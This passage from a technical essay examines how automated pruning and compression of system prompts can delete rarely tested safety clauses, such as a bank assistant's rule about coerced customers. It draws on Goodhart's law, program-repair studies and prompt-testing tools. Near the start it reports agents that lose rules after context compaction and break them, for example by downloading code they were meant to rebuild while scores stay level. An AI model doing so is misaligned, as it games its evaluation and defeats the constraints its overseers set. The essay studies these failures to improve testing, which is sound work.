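Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agents' files. An agent that forgets what it has done can open its own code, see what is unfinished, and carry on. But if the rule against using the internet appears only in the conversation, the agent can't recover it from the files.

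They then rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of each task's average however often the agent compacted its context. The new scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. The ordinary score could therefore stay level while violations became more common. These results don't show that compaction caused the cheating, because longer runs also give an agent more time to cheat and there were only a few violations at each number of compactions.

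An unchanged task score is therefore weak evidence that the constraints survived, whether in a summary or in a pruned prompt. ProgramBench's score is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes. Deleting the three rules from a prompt might even raise that score, because an agent that downloads the original source code can pass more tests. The deletion would then apply to every later run, while a bad summary affects only one session. But an engineer can compare a pruned prompt with the original before anyone uses it, whereas an agent starts working from its summary immediately.

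## Deletion as a failure of proxy objectives

The bank wants an assistant that serves all its customers well, but a pruning program cannot measure that. It uses the score on 200 graded questions, sometimes with a reward for brevity. That score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want. Some of the research on proxies, which goes back decades, helps predict which clauses pruning will remove, but other parts apply poorly to prompts.

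### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control purposes. People now usually quote a simpler version of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits this version to Strathern. The paper gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

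*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a goal and a metric. In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scorer partly selects for noise. In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in the unusual ones that optimization leads to. In the causal variant, someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. In the adversarial variant, another agent exploits the metric for its own ends.

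Most of the ways to lose a clause fit one of these:

| How the clause is lost | Closest variant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C (yen) looks useless on an unlucky set of questions | Regressional | The search selects for luck as well as quality |
| E (coercion) has no test question | Extremal | The score was a fair guide only among prompts that contained E |
| B (JSON) has no effect on a lenient grader | Regressional or extremal | The goal depends on format, but the score doesn't |
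| D and F (card numbers) each look useless alone | Extremal | Results for single deletions no longer hold once one of the pair is gone |
| A ban on internet use goes, and the agent copies the program it should rebuild | Causal | The score rises by a route that bypasses the goal |
| An attacker plants text that makes a summary omit a rule | Adversarial | Another agent benefits from the loss |

The boundaries between the variants are loose, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that they often occur together. The extremal variant is the most useful for understanding E. Any prompt that the bank's staff wrote would probably include something about fraud, so the score on ordinary questions would be a reasonable way to choose between two such prompts. A pruning program also produces prompts that no employee would write, and compares them using the same score.

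*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional variant is the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for luck. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. The bank can discount a suspiciously good score, but that won't reveal a failure that the questions don't test.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between goal and measure are distributed, with long tails favoring harm. Prompts may well have a long tail, since most removable text has no value that the score misses and a few clauses have a lot. But that is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured the distribution.

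### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens to the things a proxy leaves out. In the model, a person's utility *U* rises with each of *L* attributes of the world. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so more of one eventually means less of another. The constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 expresses this limit, where *s* lists the levels of all the attributes and *C* rises with each of them. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

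The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. The robot keeps raising the proxy's value for as long as it can. If this process settles at a final state, every uncounted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could lower an uncounted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a counted one, and increase the proxy's value further, so the state would not be final.

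Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value four things equally: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their proxy counts only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. With illustrative starting values and a floor of zero, the site might go through these states:

| | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
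|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and then falls below where it began. A designer who checked the site midway would have concluded that the proxy was working.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the final result is arbitrarily bad. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute that the proxy doesn't count must be able to fall very far. Such cases typically have diminishing returns, meaning that each unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less value the more of that attribute there already is.

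### Tokens as the shared resource

To apply the model to pruning, treat tokens as the resource and each clause as the text that secures one valued attribute. The score is the proxy, and it counts only the clauses whose effects it registers. The floor is zero tokens, which means deletion. How well the assumptions hold varies:

| Assumption | In a prompt |
|---|---|
| More of any attribute is better | False for filler and repetition |
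| The attributes share a scarce resource | True only if something makes tokens scarce |
| More of a counted attribute always raises the proxy | Usually false, since a rule that already works gains little from more text |
| Attributes change gradually | False, since a clause is either present or absent |
| The optimizer continues until it can improve no further | True of most pruning loops |

A length reward repairs most of the mismatch, because every saved token then raises the proxy. Let *T* be the set of clauses in a prompt, *S*(*T*) its score, *r* the reward per token and *L* with a subscript the length of a clause. The search maximizes

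$$F(T) = S(T) - r\sum_{i \in T} L_i$$

If the score doesn't register clause *i*, then *S* is the same with and without it, and

$$F(T \setminus \{i\}) = F(T) + r L_i$$

Deleting the clause always improves the total, so the prompt with the best total cannot contain it. This is a discrete version of the first theorem and doesn't need attributes to change gradually. The same formula gives the threshold for deleting a clause with a small measured effect.

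Pruning can reach the same result without an explicit reward for brevity. A loop that tries every deletion and keeps any that doesn't lower the score resolves every tie in favor of the shorter prompt. ProCut's fixed quota limits tokens directly, so keeping one segment means losing another.

Without such pressure, the result does not apply. The bank's prompt has only 97 tokens, so a model that can read hundreds of thousands has plenty of room for E. Deleting E does not help an optimizer that accepts only higher scores and has no preference for short prompts. This fits Han and Kim's finding that the abstention rule survived optimization when no test question required it. Most of the damage they found came from a different limit, the number of tokens allowed in a reply.

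Clauses might also compete without any budget if extra text dilutes a prompt. Removing E could then slightly improve answers to ordinary questions, but the evidence for dilution is mixed.

The theorem about arbitrarily bad outcomes doesn't apply to prompts either. Deleting a clause leaves the model's default behavior in place, which limits the loss. Removing E does serious harm, but a longer search won't increase that harm.

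Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. If the robot can hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede this is hard in practice because the set of attributes to hold fixed is large and partly unknown. Alternatively, a person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that yield the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement only for small steps, and only if the robot never wastes resources.

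For a clause, sensitivity is roughly the value of the failures it prevents per token:

$$\text{sensitivity} \approx \frac{p\,d\,h}{L}$$

where *h* is again the cost of a failure relative to an ordinary wrong answer. If *h* is 1 for every clause, E ranks last of the bank's five. If a missed coercion is as bad as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, E ranks second, behind only the JSON rule. By this reasoning, E should be one of the first clauses the bank adds to its score.

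### Program repair by deletion

Software engineers saw a very similar failure in programs that fix bugs automatically. GenProg, the best known of these, makes changes to faulty code until it finds a version that passes a set of tests. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the accepted patches from GenProg and two related systems:

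| System | Patches examined | Patches that really pass the tests | Of these, equivalent to one deletion | Defects correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

A patch counted as a deletion if it had the same effect as removing one statement or block, or as inserting a command that makes the program leave a function or stop early. Many of the patches looked more complicated than these edits.

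Faulty checks let GenProg accept 414 patches, most of which didn't actually pass the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. A patch could ruin the image and still pass, much as the bank's assistant can ignore the JSON rule and get full marks. For the PHP language, the patched version also ran the script that judged the patch, so the system could record a pass if the patch made the script crash.

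The patches that really passed usually did so because the tests covered too little. A test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. Some of these features were security checks. One version of libtiff had a badly written check for integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space that stores it. A test triggered the check when there was no overflow, but no test required the check to catch a real one. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code.

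The bank could lose E in the same way if the only question that triggered it came from an ordinary customer whom it wrongly sent to the fraud team.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can do little except delete. It removes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. For 27 of the same 105 defects, Kali found patches that passed the tests, and for 3 it found correct patches. GenProg's counts were 18 and 2, and AE's were 27 and 3. The more elaborate searches therefore achieved no more than deletion alone. Deletion was sometimes right, since in two cases the developers had also fixed the defect by deleting code.

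Better tests eliminated GenProg's bad patches but did not help it find correct ones. After Qi and colleagues corrected the checks and added tests that exposed the wrong patches, GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none, possibly in part because its possible edits included a correct fix for very few of the defects. Pruning has an advantage over patching because rejecting every deletion only leaves the bank with a longer prompt, while rejecting every patch leaves the bug unfixed.

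Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other programs, and that deletion should succeed less often where tests cover the faulty feature better. Pruning also differs from program repair because it starts from a prompt that works, while a repair program has to change something to pass a failing test. But in both cases, a test suite cannot protect behavior it doesn't cover, including security checks.

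### Rare examples in pruned networks

Engineers also prune neural networks themselves, by setting many of a network's internal numbers, or weights, to zero. This makes the network smaller and often hardly changes its accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, asked whether the small loss was spread evenly. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of object, and counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average:

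| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | n/a |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| Weights rounded to 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than a point, but for 170 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average change. Most of these classes did better than average, but the losses in the others were larger than the gains. The count for 30% pruning means little, because testing 1,000 classes at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 50 by chance.

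Hooker and colleagues also conclude that quantization (rounding) harms classes less unevenly than pruning does. This holds in comparison with 90% pruning, which lowers accuracy by four points. But at the same overall accuracy of 76.46%, quantization affected more classes than pruning did.

They also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of ImageNet's test images. Even the full network got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% overall. Hooker and colleagues interpret this as damage to the "long tail" of unusual cases. But human reviewers found that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of what the pruned networks lost was agreement with poor labels.

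Research on compressed language models supports the claim that averages hide uneven losses. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points on English questions and 21.3 points on Swahili questions. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), removing two layers from a speech model improved its overall word error rate from 21.6 to 21.1, but results for one demographic group got worse. A rule that only required the overall score to improve would have accepted that change.

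A narrow test can also hide damage to ordinary use. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) describes a pruned home assistant that still refused impossible requests but rejected four out of five valid commands. A test of refusals alone would have made it look robust.

The claim that rare cases suffer most has less support. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compares 11 compression methods on three language models with 8 to 9 billion weights each. Compression reduced accuracy proportionally more on common knowledge than on rare knowledge, although accuracy on common knowledge remained higher. This is direct evidence against the idea that compression always removes rare things first, but the study covers facts, not behavior in emergencies, and its results may not apply to much larger models.

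Results also differ on which abilities pruning preserves. *UniComp* (2026) found that one pruned Llama model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning, and that pruned models got much worse at following instructions. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites work where pruning damaged knowledge and sometimes improved instruction-following. The results seem to depend on the method and the test.

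The effects of deleting a clause from a prompt should be easier to predict than the effects of pruning a weight from a network. A clause states a requirement, so an engineer can check whether any test question triggers it. Nobody can tell from reading a single weight what will go wrong without it, because each weight contributes to many behaviors at once.

### Overfitting and poor testing

An engineer could fairly object that all these deletions come from overfitting or poor testing, and that they call for a better scoring set, not a theory of proxies. The objection is right about deletions caused by noise. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is closely related to the familiar problem that the best-scoring of many options owes part of its score to luck. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was about, and that any definition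 that includes it is very broad.

Overfitting doesn't explain the other losses. An overfitted prompt does better on the scoring set than on new questions from the same traffic, and a larger scoring set narrows that gap. A larger set wouldn't prevent the other losses, because a search that rewards shorter prompts can delete E even when its measurements are perfect, and a grader that ignores format will give the JSON rule no credit however many questions it grades.

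Those cases do involve poor testing, but how good a test is depends on who uses it. Qi and colleagues note that a weak test suite may be adequate for human developers, who understand the code and want to fix it properly, but inadequate for a repair program that only has to pass the tests. Similarly, the bank's 200 questions may be good enough for choosing between two prompts that its staff wrote, but a bad guide for a program that tries every deletion.

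The proxy account also predicts that more search makes the loss more likely. Suppose E is one of 40 clauses, and deleting it doesn't change the score. An engineer who tries deleting five clauses at random has a 12.5% chance of trying E. A program that tries every clause and keeps any deletion that doesn't lower the score is certain to remove E.

In program repair, *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016) examined 1,104 sets of possible patches. A set usually contained at most one correct patch for a defect, and wrong patches that passed every test were usually orders of magnitude more common. Larger sets contained correct patches for more defects, but a repair program could find fewer of them, partly because it first found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

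It is also possible to predict which clauses will be lost. Before pruning starts, an engineer can list the clauses that no question triggers and those whose requirements the grader ignores. A pruning program that rewards shorter prompts should delete all of them, and among clauses with equally small measured effects, the longest are most at risk. Overfitting predicts only that the pruned prompt will do worse on new questions than its score suggests. Nobody appears to have tested this by writing such a list before running the pruning program.

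Even an accurate list of predicted deletions would not show which ones do harm. Deleting either the rule about coerced customers or a sentence asking the assistant to sound cheerful may leave the score unchanged, so the theory predicts that pruning will remove both. The bank still has to find out how often customers trigger each clause, what the model would do without it, and how much harm a failure would do.

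## Testing each clause before deleting it

Programmers have long used mutation testing to check whether their tests catch faults. A tool makes one small change to a working program and runs the test suite on the altered copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the mutant counts as killed. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, which means the tests could also miss a real fault of that kind.

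Trying every possible change to a program takes a lot of computing time. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Statement Deletion Mutation Operator*, Deng, Offutt and Li (2013) argued that deleting statements alone is enough to produce very good tests. Later work largely supported them but found that this does poorly on some programs.

A pruning program and a tester can both delete a clause from a prompt and run the scoring set again. If the score doesn't change, the program treats that as a reason to drop the clause, while the tester treats it as a gap in the tests. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents after changes, includes "instruction dropout", which removes a random instruction from the prompt. According to the paper, a good agent should be sensitive to this change, and good tests should detect it.

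That assumes the instruction was doing something. No reasonable test would notice the loss of one of TextGrad's four bans on stray spaces.

### Delete the clause or write a test

In *Mutation Testing*, Wong (2013) lists three conditions for telling a mutant from the original program. A test has to run the altered statement, the alteration has to change the program's state, and that change has to reach the output. In Wong's example, the original checks whether a number is greater than 3 and the mutant checks whether it is at least 3. Only the input 3 separates them, so the mutant would pass a thousand tests that used other numbers.

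The bank's three deletions go unnoticed for different reasons. No question tests E (coercion), removing D (card numbers) happened not to change the one relevant reply, and removing B (JSON) changes replies in a way the grader ignores. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system that updates software tests, makes a similar distinction between mutants that no test reaches, which call for wider coverage, and mutants that tests reach but still pass, which mean the tests' checks are too weak.

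The remaining possibility is that the mutant is equivalent, meaning that it behaves like the original on every input. This happens in a prompt when the deleted clause only asked for what the model does anyway, and the bank should delete such a clause. No finite number of tests can prove equivalence, but the bank can check whether its tests would detect a violation of the clause by reversing the clause as well as deleting it.

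*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) uses this kind of mutation to judge tests. After one program writes a prompt that passes its tests, another rewrites the prompt to cause a specific failure, such as skipping identity checks. A separate probe confirms that the agent now misbehaves, and then the tests run again. In one of three runs, the tests missed a data-analysis agent that made up numbers. In both runs that reached this stage, they also missed an incident-response agent that skipped its runbook (written procedure).

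For a decision about a clause, the two results can be read together:

| Clause reversed | Clause deleted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Tests pass | The tests can't detect this failure, so write a test or add a check |
| Tests fail | Tests pass | The model may not need the clause on these inputs |
| Tests fail | Tests fail | Keep the clause |

The score on the 200 questions would stay the same if the bank told its assistant to answer in plain prose or to help coerced customers finish their transfers. An unchanged score after deleting B or E is therefore no evidence that either clause is unnecessary. Telling the assistant to read card numbers back would probably make it fail one question. The tests do cover D, then, but one question is too little evidence to justify deleting it.

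Reversing a clause doesn't always work, because a model may refuse the new instruction. In Rehan's experiments, 87% of the intended mutations took effect. Rehan left the other 13% out of the score and acknowledges that this may make the tests look better than they are.

### Thirty tests for each clause

Coverage-aware evaluation records which clauses each test triggers and reports the results clause by clause. For the bank, the procedure would be:

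1. List the clauses, including any requirement that appears only in an example.
2. Mark which clauses each existing test triggers.
3. Write tests for clauses that have few or none.
4. Give each requirement its own check.
5. Run each clause's tests with and without the clause, and report its failures separately.
6. Set a minimum result for each clause that any shortened prompt has to meet.

Suppose the bank wants 30 triggering tests each for B, D and E, and the assistant passes all of them with the full prompt. The last column shows 30 times each removal effect assumed earlier.

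| Clause | Existing tests | New tests | Check | Expected failures without the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (JSON) | 200 | 0 | A program parses the whole reply as JSON | 18 of 30 |
| D (card number) | 1 | 29 | A program searches the reply for the number | 12 of 30 |
| E (coercion) | 0 | 30 | A program looks for a handover to the fraud team, and a person reads the reply | 24 of 30 |

Testing clause B requires a format check but no new questions. For clauses D and E, 30 targeted tests are enough to make the loss from deleting them obvious.

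Smaller effects are harder to see. Five changed results, all for the worse, are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the table gives the probability of five new failures as well as the probability of one:

| True removal effect | At least one new failure in 30 | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 2% |
| 10% | 96% | 18% |
| 20% | Over 99% | 74% |
| 40% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

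If the bank deletes a clause and sees no new failures in 30 tests, it can be 95% confident that the removal effect is below about 10%. This is the 3/*p* rule again, applied to failures among triggering inputs. The bound assumes that the 30 tests are a fair sample of the situations that trigger the clause, which is a strong assumption for made-up tests.

If the engineer who wrote clause E also writes its tests, the tests will probably share the clause's idea of coercion. The engineer might imagine a customer who writes that someone is forcing them to send money, but real victims may have been told to say that the money is for building work. Records of real cases from the fraud team would make better tests.

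The bank also needs tests where the clause should not apply. Sending too many ordinary customers to the fraud team is harmful too, and an assistant that sent everyone there would pass all 30 tests if they included only coerced customers. Rehan's method includes pairs of inputs that differ in a single condition. For E, both customers might ask about an urgent transfer, but only one mentions a caller who told them to keep it secret.

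The bank should keep the targeted tests out of the average score on its 200 random questions, which estimates how well the assistant serves the public. If it adds the 59 new tests to that set, coerced customers will make up 12% of the questions but only 0.1% of traffic, and the average will no longer be a reliable estimate.

Testing this way doesn't have to take more model calls. For a prompt with 40 clauses and 30 tests each, the bank runs all 1,200 tests on the full prompt, then runs each clause's 30 tests again without that clause. That takes 2,400 calls, compared with 8,200 for leave-one-out on 200 questions. The bank should then run all 1,200 tests on the finished short prompt, because deleting one clause at a time doesn't reveal masking. If the program has deleted both D and F, the two card-number rules that cover for each other, the failures appear in this last run.

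These tests don't cover a requirement that nobody lists. An engineer who lists only the sentences that sound like instructions would miss a rule that appears only in an example. The tests also don't estimate *p*, because thirty successful handovers show what the assistant does with a coerced customer but not how many such customers there are.

### Minimums and false alarms

An average lets good results on common questions make up for bad results on rare ones. A minimum score for each clause prevents this, but the bank has to decide how high to set it. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of the time on D's tests even with the full prompt. If all 30 tests had to pass, the bank would reject the assistant 45% of the time. Allowing two failures would cut this to 2%, but an assistant that fails 10% of the time would then pass 41% of the time.

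If each check has a 5% chance of rejecting a harmless deletion, and the checks are independent, testing a 40-clause prompt will produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence for each rejection can bring the overall rate back to 5%. With this bank, rejecting a deletion would then take ten changed results, all for the worse. The chance of detecting the loss of D would fall from over 99% to 82%, and the checks would miss most smaller effects.

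A false alarm in pruning usually does little harm, since it only keeps a sentence that could have been deleted. It does more harm when one failed check rejects the whole shortened prompt, as in Han and Kim's selection gate, which rejected every optimized prompt on one task. The bank can avoid this by restoring the clause whose tests failed and keeping the other deletions. A few new tests will show whether the alarm was real.

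Rehan proposes, but did not test, stricter standards for more dangerous failures. An ordinary test should pass at least 9 of 10 runs, while a test that involves personal data or authorization should pass all of 50. Repeating a test measures only how much the model's replies vary on one input, so running one conversation with a coerced customer 50 times can't replace testing 50 different conversations.

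Even if the assistant makes the handover in all 30 tests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, which would mean up to 100 failures per million customers. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what happens to the people the assistant fails, and the fraud team knows more about that than the engineer does.

A person may also notice a failure that the check wasn't written to find. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that it is alerting the fraud team because the customer seems to be under duress. The program records a pass because the assistant handed the case over, but the customer may be reading the reply aloud to the fraudster.

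### Tools that write tests from the prompt

Writing 1,200 tests by hand is tedious, and several tools now generate them. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed largely at Microsoft Research. A language model reads a prompt and extracts a list of valid inputs' properties and a list of rules the output must follow, both of which the developer can edit. The model then writes tests for each rule and records which rule each test belongs to, so the developer doesn't have to map clauses to tests separately.

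It also writes an inverse of each rule and generates tests from that. For example, one prompt asks for only a word's part of speech. An inverse rule led to a test with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb and so might lead a model to give two answers. Tests from inverse rules produced more rule-breaking replies than tests from the original rules on all four models Sharma and colleagues tried.

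The PromptPex evaluation used 22 prompts. On every model tested, PromptPex's tests produced more violations on average than tests GPT-5 wrote without the extracted rules. About 89% of the extracted rules were in the prompts. Some of the others covered points the prompt left unspecified, such as whether a news classifier may add an explanation to its answer, so a developer who reads the list could find a requirement that nobody had written down.

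To check for missing rules, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt each prompt from its extracted rules and compared how often the original and rebuilt prompts failed. The failure rates showed 96.8% agreement. This is a lenient measure, because two prompts can fail equally often while breaking different rules.

A more serious limitation for the bank is that PromptPex's rules describe only the output, and the model that judges compliance doesn't see the input. That model can check whether a reply is valid JSON or contains a full card number, so it works well for B and D, but it can't check whether a polite explanation of how to make a transfer went to somebody under coercion. PromptPex also doesn't handle multi-turn conversations or prompts that include retrieved documents, which matters because the bank's assistant answers from supplied policy text.

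Generated tests can also be unrealistic. One asks for the part of speech of "shenative", which is not a word. Sharma and colleagues praise such tests as creative but valid, yet elsewhere they describe made-up words as invalid inputs.

PromptPex counts a test as effective if the model breaks a rule with the full prompt in place. To measure the effect of removing a clause, the bank instead needs tests that the assistant passes with the clause and fails without it. A test that it fails both times shows that the clause doesn't work in that case, but not what the clause contributes in other cases.

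A 2026 method starts from tests that already exist and finds the requirements they miss. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, apply it to prompts that ask a model to write code. The method asks a language model whether a test follows from the prompt, and computes *H*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to "yes". It then increases the model's attention to one requirement and computes *H* again. The test *T* covers requirement *i* if

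$$H(T \mid \text{requirement } i \text{ emphasised}) - H(T \mid \text{whole prompt}) < \tau$$

where τ is a threshold of zero or slightly below, which Tambon and colleagues tuned on a few examples.

One of their prompts asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, converts the result to binary, and returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. Suppose the generated code leaves out the last rule. Two ordinary tests run every line and pass. A third test, with *n* greater than *m*, exposes the fault, but a tool that counts executed lines would mark it as redundant because it runs no new lines. Someone would have to compare the tests with the prompt to notice the missing rule.

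Tambon and colleagues collected 156 programs with faults that the existing tests had missed, and had GPT-4.1 nano write more tests. Depending on the condition, they gave the model either the faulty code with the untested lines marked or the prompt with the untested requirements marked.

| Benchmark | Faults found from marked code | Faults found from marked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 16 of 88 (18%) | 43 of 88 (49%) |
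| LiveCodeBench | 16 of 68 (24%) | 39 of 68 (57%) |

The difference is large, but the marks may not account for all of it. Tests written from marked code triggered different behavior in 61% of the HumanEval+ faults, but in most of those cases no test passed on the correct program and failed on the faulty one. A model that has just read faulty code may copy its mistakes into the expected answers. The comparison has no condition with an unmarked prompt, so part of the gain could come from reading the requirements rather than from the marks. The method also needs access to a model's internal attention, which companies that sell closed models don't provide. For a five-clause system prompt, a person could do the mapping by hand in an afternoon.

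Rehan's TDAD turns a written specification into a finished prompt. Its test writer may include a test only if it can cite the part of the specification that requires the behavior. Rehan tried it three times on each of four agents, then repeated the runs after changing each specification. It produced a prompt that passed all its tests in 11 of 12 runs with the original specifications and 7 of 12 with the changed ones. A typical run cost $2 to $3.

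In two of the failed runs, the generated tests contradicted each other, so no prompt could have passed them all. The model that wrote the tests also avoided hostile or profane messages, even for an agent meant to detect abuse. Rehan attributes this to the model's safety training and recommends having people write the tests in such cases. A model asked to imitate a fraudster's victim might similarly hold back.

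### Tests that the search has already used

Once a program uses the clause tests to choose deletions, the tests are no longer independent, as with any reused scoring set. Rehan therefore stores 30 to 60% of the tests where the program that revises the prompt can't read them.

The finished prompts passed every visible test, but they passed 97% of the hidden tests for the first version of the specifications and 78% for the second. The hidden tests were mostly paraphrases, borderline values and matched pairs, so some of the failures may come from harder questions rather than overfitting. Either way, passing every visible test did not reliably predict passing the hidden tests for the second version.

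The bank could set aside half of its 30 tests per clause for a final check. But with 15 tests and no failures, the removal effect could still be as high as 18%, so writing 60 tests per clause would be better. If a reserved test fails and the engineer changes the prompt in response, that test becomes part of the search and is no longer independent evidence, so the next final check needs a new one.

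### Anthropic's line-by-line ablations

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in which wider testing changed the company's decision about one instruction. While preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write too much, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026.

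Users were already complaining about the quality of Claude Code, partly because of two earlier changes unrelated to the prompt. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

In this case the tests missed the harm from an added line, but the same gap in testing could hide the harm from deleting a needed clause. The line-by-line ablation was useful only after Anthropic had widened the set of evaluations. The evidence is limited because the post doesn't give the number of evaluations or their margins of error. If there were many, one could have dropped by chance, though the same drop on two models makes that less likely.

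Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue its line-by-line ablations. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also plans trial periods and gradual releases. It made the 80% cut to that prompt three months later.

In Willison's interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (July 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic says the team isn't completely confident that a change to the system prompt is an improvement. The team began with tests of coding ability and is now adding tests of behavior based on user complaints, such as Claude Code telling users to go to sleep or stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. Wu describes the resulting tests as "not 100% coverage".

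Her team also reread its instructions and found some that were correct in about 90% of cases, such as one to always verify a change to a web page. They softened the wording to allow for the other 10%. Testing an instruction on cases where it shouldn't apply could reveal the same problem. Older models still get the full prompt, because a clause can be unnecessary on one model and needed on another.

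Complaints are a good source of tests for annoyances that many people notice, but they are a slower way to find out that deleting clause E did harm. A customer who sends money to a fraudster may not report it for weeks, and the bank may never connect the loss to a sentence missing from a prompt.

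## Protecting clauses from deletion

Tests can show that clause E works, but they don't stop anyone from deleting it, so the bank also has to protect it. Protections range from a note asking people to be careful, to software that does the clause's job even if the clause is deleted.

### Comments, reviewers and markers

The weakest protection is a comment explaining why a clause exists. For E, the comment might describe the case that led to the clause, name the fraud team as its owner, and list its tests. This helps a person deciding whether to delete E, but it has no effect on a program that only compares scores.

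The program may also delete a comment that explains a clause if the comment is inside the prompt. In an example from Bai and colleagues, their compressor SkillZip kept an instruction to verify each intermediate product and sum but cut the reason, which was to prevent digit errors. Reasons are better kept in a separate file, where they add no tokens to the prompt.

Human review is stronger because nothing is deleted until someone approves it. Anyone at the bank would see that E matters, even if no test question mentions coercion. But a reviewer with 200 deletions to approve, each labelled "score unchanged", may stop reading carefully. Rewritten text is harder to review than deleted text because the reviewer has to notice that a sentence's meaning has changed.

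The bank can also mark text that a program must leave alone. LLMLingua, a family of Microsoft tools, uses a small language model to find and remove tokens that seem inessential. According to Microsoft's *LLMLingua Series*, a user can exempt a section by wrapping it in a tag with the option `compress=False`, or give each section its own compression rate. A later version, LLMLingua-2, also accepts a list of tokens to keep, called `force_tokens`.

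The documentation's example is a transcript of a council meeting in which the speaker labels are exempt from compression. All the labels survive, but an unprotected item proposing to give $200 to the friends of a public library loses both the amount and the recipient.

For E, exempting the whole clause would be safer than listing individual tokens to keep. A list containing "coerced" and "fraud" could preserve both words but lose the instruction that connects them. The tags that mark a protected section also work only in the program that reads them, so an employee or another compressor could still delete that section.

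Some tools check the finished prompt instead. According to its PyPI page, the Python library *prompt-compress* searches for the parts of a system prompt to keep, then checks whether the persona and placeholders survived and whether the result is similar in meaning to the original. The similarity check is weak protection for a rare rule. E would be 1% of a 4,000-token prompt, so losing it might hardly change the similarity.

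### Hard constraints in the search

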